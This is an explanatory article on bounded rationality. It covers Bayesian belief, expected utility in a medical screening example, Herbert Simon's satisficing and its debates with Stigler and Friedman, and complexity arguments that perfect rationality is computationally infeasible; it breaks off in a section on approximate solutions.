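# Bounded rationality: why finite minds cannot be perfectly rational, and how far they can correct their own biases

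## What perfect rationality demands

Bounded rationality is reasoning and choosing well given limited information, time and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, coined the term in the 1950s. Economists of the time modelled people as ideal calculators, and Simon objected that a useful model should fit what organisms can actually find out and work out. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since taken up the idea. An agent with limited powers will make mistakes, some of them systematic, which raises the question of how well it can find and fix them using those same powers.

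Agents are usually judged against a standard of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility given its evidence, and the reasoning this requires takes no time or effort. This definition combines a theory of belief with a theory of value.

### Degrees of belief

A doctor may think an illness unlikely, probable or nearly certain. Her credence, or degree of belief, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is. Suppose she lists the possibilities so that exactly one of them must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, her credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and her credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. Credences that follow these rules of probability are called coherent.

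The best-known argument for the rules uses betting. Someone who has a credence of 0.75 that it will rain and 0.30 that it will not, and who accepts any bet priced at her credence, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. She spends $105 and collects $100, so she loses $5 whatever the weather. Critics reply that a confident person may hate betting, and that a sure loss of money seems more like a practical fault than a fault in belief. Some philosophers therefore appeal to accuracy instead, arguing that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

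The standard rule for updating credences on new evidence is conditionalization. The agent sets her credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. This rule determines how she revises her starting credences, or priors, but not what those priors should be. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The dispute matters less where a well-measured frequency exists, as in much of medical screening.

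### A positive test

The standard teaching example also comes from screening. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) uses these figures for breast cancer. One woman in a hundred has the illness (the base rate). A woman who has it tests positive 90% of the time (the sensitivity), and a woman who does not have it tests positive 9% of the time (the false-positive rate). How likely is it that a woman who tests positive is ill?

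Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid \text{ill})\,P(\text{ill})}{P(+ \mid \text{ill})\,P(\text{ill}) + P(+ \mid \text{healthy})\,P(\text{healthy})}$$

$$= \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0981} \approx 9.2\%$$

Counting the women in each group makes the result less surprising. Of 1,000 women, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and about 89 of those test positive too. A positive result excludes the roughly 902 women who test negative, leaving about 98, of whom 9 are ill. The test has therefore raised the probability of illness about ninefold, from 1% to about 9%.

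Whether to treat her is a further question, and it depends on what is at stake. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it as

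$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose that treatment is worth +50 to a woman who is ill and −10 to one who is healthy, who suffers the side effects for nothing.

| | Ill (9.2%) | Healthy (90.8%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | +50 | −10 | about −4.5 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

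Each column measures only what treatment adds, so the zeros do not mean that untreated illness is as good as health. Treating a woman cannot change whether she was already ill, so the choice depends only on what treatment adds. The sum is 0.092 × 50 − 0.908 × 10, or about −4.5, and because this is below zero, the perfectly rational doctor does not treat.

She would treat if the probability of illness rose above one in six, where the expected gain from treatment equals the expected harm. If a second test were also positive, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the probability would rise to about 50% and the expected utility of treatment to about +20.

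### What the numbers mean

Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, which can differ from what the outcome is worth in money. The encyclopedia retells an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper could not, because the ducats he would stake matter more to him than the ones he might win. Utility can also reflect unselfish preferences, so someone who would rather give to charity than dine well assigns the gift a higher utility.

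A rational choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how the outcomes rank. If the value of treating the ill rises from +50 to +200, the ranking stays the same, but the expected utility of treatment becomes about +9 and the recommendation reverses. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Why suppose that anyone's preferences have this much structure? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from simpler conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states for prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities:

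- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and never ranks them in a circle.
- Continuity: if she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- Independence: if she ranks P above Q, she keeps that ranking when each comes mixed with the same chance of a third prospect R.

An agent who meets all three conditions chooses as if she had attached a utility to each outcome and picked the prospect with the highest expected utility. The theorem concerns only the pattern of her choices, so she doesn't have to calculate expected utilities.

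Philosophers still dispute parts of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing means to given ends, and sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret $P_A(o)$ when an act is evidence about a state of the world that it does not cause. None of these disputes affects the screening case, where the stakes are modest and the probabilities are known.

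### Beyond the small case

The doctor had only two acts and two states of the world to consider, and she was given the numbers. Perfect rationality requires the same performance in every situation. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, describes the ideal as a complete and consistent preference order and probability measure "over all possible contingencies".

Perfect rationality first requires the agent to know all her options. A real doctor could repeat the test, order a biopsy, wait three months or refer the patient to someone else, and the better of two options may be a poor choice among six. The agent must also assign a utility to every outcome of every option, including outcomes that differ in ways she has never had to compare, such as a small risk of death against a year of anxiety. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa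 and Tversky describe the assumption that a decision maker can always make up her mind coherently as "mind boggling", although all three worked within the tradition that makes it.

A perfectly rational agent's beliefs must also be coherent across everything she has an opinion on, not only within one problem. She must draw every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. A doctor who accepts the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate is committed to a 9.2% chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease, and she falls short of the ideal if she fails to notice this.

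Finally, perfect rationality requires that thinking take no time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximizes its expected utility "at every instant", given the information it has acquired. An agent that works out the right treatment a week after the patient needed it has not met that standard, however sound its reasoning.

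### Rational and wrong

A perfectly rational agent, as defined here, does not need to know all the facts because, as Russell and Subramanian point out, it takes the expectation according to its own beliefs. Some economic models are stricter and assume an "economic man" who has complete information about his options and perfect foresight of what will follow from each.

In the screening case, 98 women test positive and 9 of them are ill. Someone who knew the facts would treat only those 9. The perfectly rational doctor treats none of the 98, because she cannot tell the 9 from the other 89, and treating everyone would gain 450 units of utility and lose 890. Her policy is the better one on her evidence even though it goes badly for nine patients, so a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad. Likewise, a doctor who treats everyone and happens to save the next patient has not reasoned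 well. Perfect rationality also requires only that an agent pursue her ends consistently, whatever they are.

### Three questions about a decision

Gigerenzer gave the screening problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them estimated the chance of cancer at between 80% and 90%, and another 19% estimated it at 1%. After the session, 87% could work out the right answer. These results bear on three questions, which researchers on judgment call normative, descriptive and prescriptive.

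The normative question is what standard doctors' judgments should meet, and by Bayes' rule the correct answer is 9.2%. The descriptive question is how doctors actually judge, which only observation can settle. The prescriptive question is how to help real doctors do better, and Gigerenzer's answer was to teach them to turn percentages into counts of women. Bell and colleagues note that each kind of answer has its own test: a descriptive model should match observed choices, a normative one should be an acceptable idealization of rational choice, and a prescriptive one should help people decide better. So it is not evidence against Bayes' rule that most of the gynaecologists missed 9.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms define correct addition for children and adults alike, but nobody would use them to teach a child to add.

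Prescriptive claims need separate testing. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two problems of the same kind, one about poisonous mushrooms, stated in percentages, and one about choir members, stated in counts. About a third solved the first and 68% the second. After an hour's training, 64% and 89% did. Each format was used with a different problem, so the problems themselves may explain some of the gap. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even with counts, performance is often poor. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021) cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which average performance was about 24% with counts, against 4% with probabilities.

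### Bias and random error

A bias is a systematic deviation of judgments from a stated standard. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, contrasts it with deviation that is "just the result of random error". Random errors fall on both sides of the right answer and tend to cancel out in a large group, but the gynaecologists' errors did not. Even if every doctor outside the 60% had answered zero, the group's average would have been at least 48%, about five times too high. Such an error also changes what a doctor does, because at a probability of 85%, a treatment worth −4.5 appears to be worth +41.

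In that case the responses could be judged against a correct answer. For many decisions no answer is correct for everyone, because people want different things, and Baron notes that researchers then usually check whether a person's responses are consistent with one another. Bell and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients, students and physicians chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Some read the results as survival rates, and 37% of them chose treatment B. Others read the same results as death rates, and 61% of them chose it. Either choice could be reasonable, but it is inconsistent for preferences to change with the wording when both descriptions give the same information.

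### Finite agents and self-correction

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent's behavior as a function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next act. A program produces this behavior, running on an architecture that can run only some programs. A finite agent's architecture has limited memory and can perform only a limited number of steps in a given time. People, companies and computers are all finite agents. While a finite agent is still working out what to do, its function returns a null act, so from the outside it appears to be doing nothing.

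Self-correction is a finite agent's revision of its own judgment, choice or way of reasoning that brings it closer to the standard. Feedback may prompt the revision, but the agent carries it out. The doctor who moved from 1% to 9.2% when the test came back was learning rather than correcting herself, because 1% was not an error given the evidence she had then. A colleague who first answered 85%, rechecked the figures and arrived at 9.2% did correct himself. But he has not removed the bias unless he also changes the habit that produced 85%, since it may produce the same error with the next patient.

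People can also notice an error without knowing what to change. When the experimenters in the lung-cancer study showed people that their answers conflicted, most were inclined to revise them but unsure which of the two preferences to give up.

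## Simon's bounded rationality and the idea of good enough

Simon came to bounded rationality through the study of public administration. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalled a field study from 1934–35 in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they argued constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The standard advice in economics was to shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Simon concluded that the managers did not do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar of supervision did. The two men also had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where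 children played with adult guidance.

Simon generalized the point in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, arguing that real administrators fall short of the perfect rationality that classical economic theory assumes. But as he later admitted, the book treated bounded rationality largely as a "residual category", meaning whatever falls short of omniscience, and did not formally explain how people with these limits choose. He offered a formal account in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The phrase "bounded rationality" does not occur in that paper. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, date its first appearance to 1957.

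### The 1955 model

Simon's model has the same basic parts as expected utility theory, with utilities called pay-offs, but it adds the set of options that the agent actually considers, which may be much smaller than the set open to her. What she considers depends partly on her experience. In a 1958 study by Simon and Dearborn, business executives read the same description of a company's difficulties. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. An executive who never thinks of reorganizing the company cannot compare that option with the others, and weighing the others carefully will not show her that she missed it.

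The boldest simplification reduces pay-offs to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house, for example, might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. That boundary is his aspiration level, the standard an option must meet before he will accept it. Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, he only needs to decide whether each one is satisfactory. Two values can also approximate a finer scale when improvements beyond the boundary matter little, as they might for a seller who needs $15,000 to clear a debt.

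The agent then picks a set of outcomes that would satisfy her and looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. Simon later called this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. This version of the rule ignores probabilities, and it can leave an agent with no acceptable option. The doctor in the screening case might regard both treating a healthy woman and leaving an ill one untreated as unsatisfactory. Each of her two options risks one of these outcomes, so she has to look for another option, such as a second test, or lower her standard. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the chances, they were reluctant to stay within the given options and tried to invent safer ones. He called this evidence "crude empiricism".

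Satisficing also reduces the information an agent needs. She may start with only a vague idea of which outcomes follow from which options, and finding out may take time or money. An agent who wants the best option has a reason to investigate all of them, since any one could be the best. A satisficer can investigate only those that look promising and stop at the first that is good enough. If pay-offs have only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, more information cannot improve on a satisfactory option, so she never has to estimate what the information would be worth.

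Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions in chess. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's possible replies, and tried another move if one of them spoiled the win. In each position he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations.

The method's inventor analysed only two positions, which is slim evidence, but later research on expert players points the same way. Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* reviewed work, begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which showed that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. They also remember many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them. The method's saving in calculation depends on this memory, because a beginner who could not recognize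 a won position at sight would have to keep searching.

A selective search can miss things, as Simon noted in an earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, also titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953). An attacking chess player may have mistaken a defensible position for a won one, or looked at only one part of the board, and the defender tries to find the lines that the attacker has analysed wrongly. Someone choosing a house or a career usually has no such opponent and must find his errors himself.

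### Several standards at once

Many choices involve goals that have no common measure. Simon gave the example of comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. Expected utility theory requires the agent to combine these into a single number. Simon instead set an aspiration level for each goal and counted an option as satisfactory if it met every level.

Suppose a woman wants a salary of at least $50,000 and a commute of at most 40 minutes. A job that pays $55,000 with a 35-minute commute meets both requirements, but one that pays $90,000 with a 45-minute commute does not. She never has to decide how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth, which helps if she doesn't know. If she does know, the rule may make her turn down a job she would have preferred.

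The same rule applies to group decisions, where a plan passes if it gives every member an acceptable result. It also applies to choices under uncertainty, where an option passes if every possible outcome is good enough.

A fixed standard can leave an agent with several acceptable options or none. If she examines options one at a time, she takes the first that meets the standard, so her choice may depend on the order in which she sees them. Simon suggested that her standard, which he called the aspiration level, falls when she finds no acceptable option and rises when she finds them easily. She can also consider more options when good ones are scarce and fewer when they are plentiful. The more persistent she is, the more she relies on widening the search and the less on lowering her standard.

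Adjusting an aspiration level is a simple form of self-correction, and it does not require a theory of why the old level was wrong. But a level that is too high is easier to notice than one that is too low. A house seller who holds out for too much sees weeks pass without a sale, while one who asks too little sells on the first day and may never learn that he could have got more. Even if he does learn, raising his aspiration level helps him only if he has another house to sell.

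### The structure of the environment

How well a simple rule works depends on where the agent uses it. Simon explored this in a 1956 companion paper, imagining an organism whose only need is food. It lives on a bare surface dotted with small heaps of food and can see only a short way. It wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes to it and eats.

The organism's chance of survival depends heavily on how common food is. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees 1,000 new points with each step and can take 100 steps before it starves, so it sees 100,000 points in all. If one point in 10,000 has food, scattered at random, the chance that it finds none is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If food is ten times rarer, the chance of starving rises to about 37%. The organism and its rule are the same in both cases, but better planning would gain it almost nothing in the first.

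Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the agent's computing abilities as the other. Both blades are needed to cut, so a psychologist who studies only the mind, or an economist who studies only the market, cannot explain what people do. Gigerenzer and others later developed this idea under the name "ecological rationality".

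An agent's environment can be defined to include some of the agent's own physical and mental limits. Simon pointed out that an animal's top speed limits what it can do just as an external obstacle does, and that a limit on computing power can likewise be treated as one of the fixed conditions under which the agent must choose.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

By 1976 Simon thought that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational." He called behavior substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. To judge whether behavior is substantively rational, an observer needs to know the agent's goals and situation. Judging procedural rationality also requires knowing how the agent reached the decision.

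Simon illustrated the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Given the prices and contents of the foods, there is a correct answer, and anyone who buys that diet is substantively rational, even if she chose it by luck. A student of procedural rationality would ask how she found it and whether a quicker method was available. In some problems, a best answer exists but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Simon's example was a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through a long list of cities. Simon argued that a useful theory of rationality for such problems has to be about good methods of searching, because telling people to take the shortest route doesn't help them if they can't identify it.

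Limited computing power does not explain every failure, though. Simon described experiments in which people predicted the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time, but people almost never did this. They looked for a pattern that did not exist and guessed X about 70% of the time, so they were right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Since the better strategy also takes less thought, a shortage of computing power alone cannot explain the mistake.

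Simon thought that when a problem is too hard to solve exactly, people can either find the best answer to a simplified version or find a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. He considered neither approach better in general. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he had used the first to help companies schedule production when demand fluctuated. They assumed that all the cost functions were quadratic, which made the best decision rule linear and easy to compute. It also meant that the only thing managers needed to know about future sales was their expected value. The rule was optimal for the simplified model, but at best satisfactory for a real factory.

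In 1961 Muth used this special case as a model of rational behavior under uncertainty and proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. This became known as rational expectations theory. Simon noted the irony that a simplification he had regarded as satisficing had become a defence of perfect rationality.

### Is satisficing just optimizing with search costs?

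In 1961, the economist George Stigler published an influential analysis of search, using the example of buying a second-hand car. Stigler's buyer keeps looking until the expected gain from looking further no longer exceeds the cost. On this view, someone who stops at a good enough car is maximizing once the cost of searching is included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many economists still treat bounded rationality this way, as the problem of finding the best choice under constraints.

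The house sale shows what is right in the objection. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, that each further offer costs the seller $200 in waiting, and that he cannot go back to an offer he has refused. If he could have *r* dollars now, another offer would benefit him only if it were higher than *r*. His expected gain from waiting for one more is

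$$\int_r^{20{,}000} \frac{y-r}{10{,}000}\,dy = \frac{(20{,}000-r)^2}{20{,}000}$$

The best acceptance price makes this gain equal to the $200 cost of waiting. That gives (20,000 − *r*)² = 4,000,000, so *r* = 18,000. One offer in five is above $18,000, and those offers exceed it by $1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is $200.

| Lowest price he accepts ($) | Average number of offers | Average sale price ($) | Average cost of waiting ($) | Average net proceeds ($) |
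|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 200 | 14,800 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 17,500 | 400 | 17,100 |
| 16,000 | 2.5 | 18,000 | 500 | 17,500 |
| 18,000 | 5 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 19,000 | 10 | 19,500 | 2,000 | 17,500 |
| 19,900 | 100 | 19,950 | 20,000 | −50 |

The optimal rule is to take the first offer of at least $18,000, which is what a satisficer with that aspiration level would do. Simon knew this, and the appendix to his 1955 paper, published six years before Stigler's article, contains a more general version of the calculation. In it, the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets the best prices afterwards. In the table, this condition holds at $18,000, where the acceptance price equals the average net proceeds.

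Simon replied that to find the best price, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. In this example he also needs to know the cost of waiting. If he wrongly believes that offers range up to $30,000, he will use the same method to calculate that he should hold out for about $27,200, and he will never sell. He could avoid this by starting with several hypotheses about the market and updating them after each offer, but then he would need a prior over possible markets and a harder calculation at every step. In his Nobel lecture, Simon objected that theories like Stigler's multiply the decision maker's computational problems, because he must also work out the costs and benefits of more accurate calculation. This could lead to a regress in which each decision about how much to think requires another.

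Simon's own seller uses what he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". He starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts. If he starts at $20,000 and lowers his price by $500 after each refusal, he will sell after about six offers on average and net about $17,400, or 97% of the optimum, without calculating any probabilities. He still needs a sensible starting price. If he starts at $30,000, he goes through twenty more refusals at a cost of $4,000 and nets about $13,400, less than he would get by taking the first offer.

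Stigler's approach works mathematically, and Simon conceded that adaptive aspiration levels might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs. But the two theories can make different predictions about what people do in the meantime. An optimizer who knows the market will still hold out for $18,000 after ten poor offers, because he has learned nothing new from them, whereas a satisficer will have lowered his price. If the cost of waiting doubles to $400, the optimizer immediately drops his price to about $17,200, while a satisficer who adjusts only to the offers he receives will not react. An optimizer who is still learning about the market would be harder to tell apart from a satisficer, since he too might lower his price after a run of poor offers.

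The equivalence also depends on having a single scale. Simon acknowledged in 1955 that if pay-offs and search costs could both be measured in money, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. But he argued that agents generally don't know these costs or how to weigh one goal against another. The woman choosing a job by salary and commute has no single quantity to maximize unless she is given an exchange rate between the two.

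Satisficing may also be too flexible to test. Giarlotta and Petralia note that its meaning depends so much on context that its testable implications may be unclear. If a seller refuses $15,500 and later accepts $15,200, a defender of the theory can always say that the seller's aspiration level fell. Researchers can limit such after-the-fact explanations by measuring aspirations separately from choices, as Werner Güth did in a 2010 study that Giarlotta and Petralia describe.

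### The "as if" defence

Milton Friedman had offered economists a more general defence in 1953. He argued that they should judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. Economists could then accept that nobody calculates expected utilities and still model people as if they did. Friedman gave the example of the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance but often predicts well.

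Simon answered that the law predicts well only where air resistance is small, so that the assumption is nearly true. Nobody would use it to predict how a heavy object sinks in molasses. He also teased economists for insisting that businesses maximize while settling for good-enough theories themselves.

Simon's more substantial argument was that the successful predictions did not favour maximizing over other decision rules. Economists often cited the fact that people usually buy less of a good when its price rises, but he pointed out, quoting Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, that many other rules lead to the same result. For example, shoppers with $100 each who divided it at random between bread and everything else would spend $50 on bread on average. They would buy an average of ten loaves at $5 each but only five at $10, so demand would fall as the price rose even though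 none of them was maximizing anything.

Since data on whole markets could not settle the matter, Simon recommended watching individuals decide. He said Friedman's approach would make sense "if we had no microscopes", but psychologists could observe decisions almost second by second. When they tested expected utility theory on anything beyond very simple gambles, it often failed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people sometimes gave far too little weight to what they already knew and at other times hardly responded to new evidence. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found equally large departures from the theory in decisions about whether to buy flood insurance. These findings count against the claim that people behave as if they maximize, because they concern what people chose and not only whether they did the calculations.

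A follower of Friedman could reply that individual errors may not matter for predictions about whole markets. Simon accepted that the classical theory might work for stable economies close to competitive equilibrium. In other economies, he argued, predictions about markets change with the assumptions about how people decide, so economists should rerun their models under different assumptions before giving policy advice.

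The evidence for satisficing itself was more uneven. Laboratory studies of problem solving supported it. Most used simple puzzles, but some used tasks such as chess and medical diagnosis. The evidence on companies came mainly from case studies. Simon thought almost all of these were consistent with his model, but he acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how to use them to test it formally. By 1978 he had a stronger case that people do not maximize expected utility than that companies satisfice.

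## Why perfect rationality takes too much computation

Simon argued that people and companies do not calculate as the classical theory assumes. A stronger claim is that no finite agent could, because the calculations would take too long on any machine. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent must solve certain problems in every situation, such as keeping all her beliefs consistent.
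2. As the number of her beliefs grows, the cost of solving these problems outgrows any fixed budget of time and memory.
3. Every real agent has a fixed budget.

If all three premises are true, no real agent with enough beliefs is perfectly rational. Hardly anyone disputes that real agents have limited computational resources, a condition that Cherniak (1983) calls "the finitary predicament" in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*. But even reading a list aloud exceeds fixed resources if the list is long enough, so the argument matters only if perfect rationality takes too much computation for the number of beliefs that real agents have.

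### Checking beliefs for consistency

Suppose a doctor believes that her patient's infection is viral or bacterial, that it is not viral, and that it is not bacterial. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot, so she will miss the contradiction if she compares her beliefs only in pairs. She can find it with a truth table, which has one row for each way the basic propositions can be true or false. A set of beliefs is consistent if they are all true in at least one row. The doctor's beliefs involve two basic propositions, "it is viral" and "it is bacterial", so her table has four rows. In each row, at least one of her beliefs is false.

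Each independent proposition added to a truth table doubles the number of rows. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak used this to argue that nobody could check even a small set of beliefs with a truth table. With 138 independent propositions there are only 9,453 pairs to compare, but the truth table has 2<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need about 10<sup>16</sup> years, or about 800,000 times the age of the universe.

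The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates 20 billion years on an "ultra-fast supercomputer" for 140 beliefs, which need four times as many rows. That implies a machine about two million times faster than the one just described. Better hardware helps little, because a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more propositions in the same time.

An agent whose credences were always coherent would be solving the consistency problem, even if she never explicitly checked her beliefs for consistency. If someone tosses 138 fair coins out of her sight and asks her about a complicated claim describing how they landed, her credence must equal the fraction of possible outcomes in which the claim is true. That fraction is zero if the claim contradicts itself and above zero if it does not, so anyone could find out whether the claim is consistent by asking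 her for odds.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

The slowness of truth tables doesn't show that the problem itself is hard, because another method might be faster. For example, someone could check whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor by trying every possible divisor, but they would never finish. Euclid's method instead divides repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it never takes more than about five divisions per digit, or 2,000 in this case.

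Complexity theorists therefore ask how the cost of the best possible method grows with the size of the problem. They treat a problem as manageable if some method's cost is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but no method, known or unknown, keeps the cost manageable as it grows. A problem is intractable, for example, if even the best method has an exponential cost, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The difference between polynomial and exponential costs is small at first and then enormous, as these times for a machine that performs a billion steps a second show:

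| Size of problem (*n*) | Time for *n*<sup>3</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 138 | 3 milliseconds | about 10<sup>25</sup> years |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to confirm once someone supplies the right evidence. Checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent is one of them. If a friend points to a row of the truth table that makes all her beliefs true, she can verify it quickly, even if finding it took ages. Another is whether Simon's travelling salesman can visit all his cities in under 1,000 miles. He can confirm a proposed route by adding up the distances, but 20 cities can be visited in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, far too many to try. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a method that takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for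 *n* cities, which cuts the work for 20 cities to about 420 million steps, but the number still grows exponentially as cities are added.

An agent may therefore find it easy to recognize a correction but very hard to establish that none is needed. If a colleague shows the salesman a shorter route, he can confirm in minutes that it is shorter than his own, but he has no comparably quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists.

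A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would yield a polynomial method for every problem in NP. Consistency checking, the salesman's problem and thousands of other problems are NP-hard, and despite decades of searching nobody has found a polynomial method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which would mean that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consistency checking seems to become even harder when agents also reason about what they and other people know.

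### From beliefs to probabilities

Expected utility theory uses credences instead of all-or-nothing beliefs, and credences create computational problems of their own. Suppose a doctor keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient. These can combine in 2<sup>30</sup> ways, so a full joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination, takes over a billion numbers.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded that people cannot revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because the computation required grows too quickly with the number of beliefs. *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) explains that Harman relied on an equation that seems to require 2<sup>*n*</sup> additions to update one belief in a system of *n*. Harman took this to show that belief must be all or nothing.

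Millgram replied that most of a person's beliefs have no direct bearing on one another. His beliefs about the corner grocery store are relevant to his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there. Once he has decided how likely the paper is to be a genuine copy of *The New York Times*, he can ignore his other beliefs about the store.

A Bayesian network represents this kind of structure as a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, and a table of probabilities for each variable. If each of the doctor's 30 facts depends on at most three others, no table needs more than 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 numbers, and the whole network needs at most 240. Updating can also be fast. If there is never more than one path between any two variables, the time it takes is proportional to the length of the longest path.

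Millgram also argued that Harman's own proposal might be harder to carry out than the one Harman rejected. Harman wanted people to judge changes of belief by how much they improve coherence, including how well the beliefs support one another. If measuring coherence means adding up the support one belief gives another along every path between them, the task is the network reliability problem, which is at least as hard as counting the rows of a truth table that make a formula true. Millgram put this forward tentatively because Harman never defined coherence precisely.

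Even a compact network can be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. This is because a network can represent a claim like the one about how the 138 coins landed, with one variable for each coin and one for each "and", "or" and "not" in the claim. Each of the added logical variables depends on at most two others, so the tables stay small. The last variable records whether the whole claim is true, and its probability is above zero only if the claim is consistent. A quick way to calculate probabilities in every network could therefore also be used to check consistency quickly.

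### Would an approximate answer do?

A doctor does not need a probability to ten decimal places, and some NP-hard problems become tractable when an approximate answer is enough. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, so that every street has a camera at one end or both. Finding the minimum number of cameras is NP-hard, but a simple polynomial-time method never uses more than twice the minimum.

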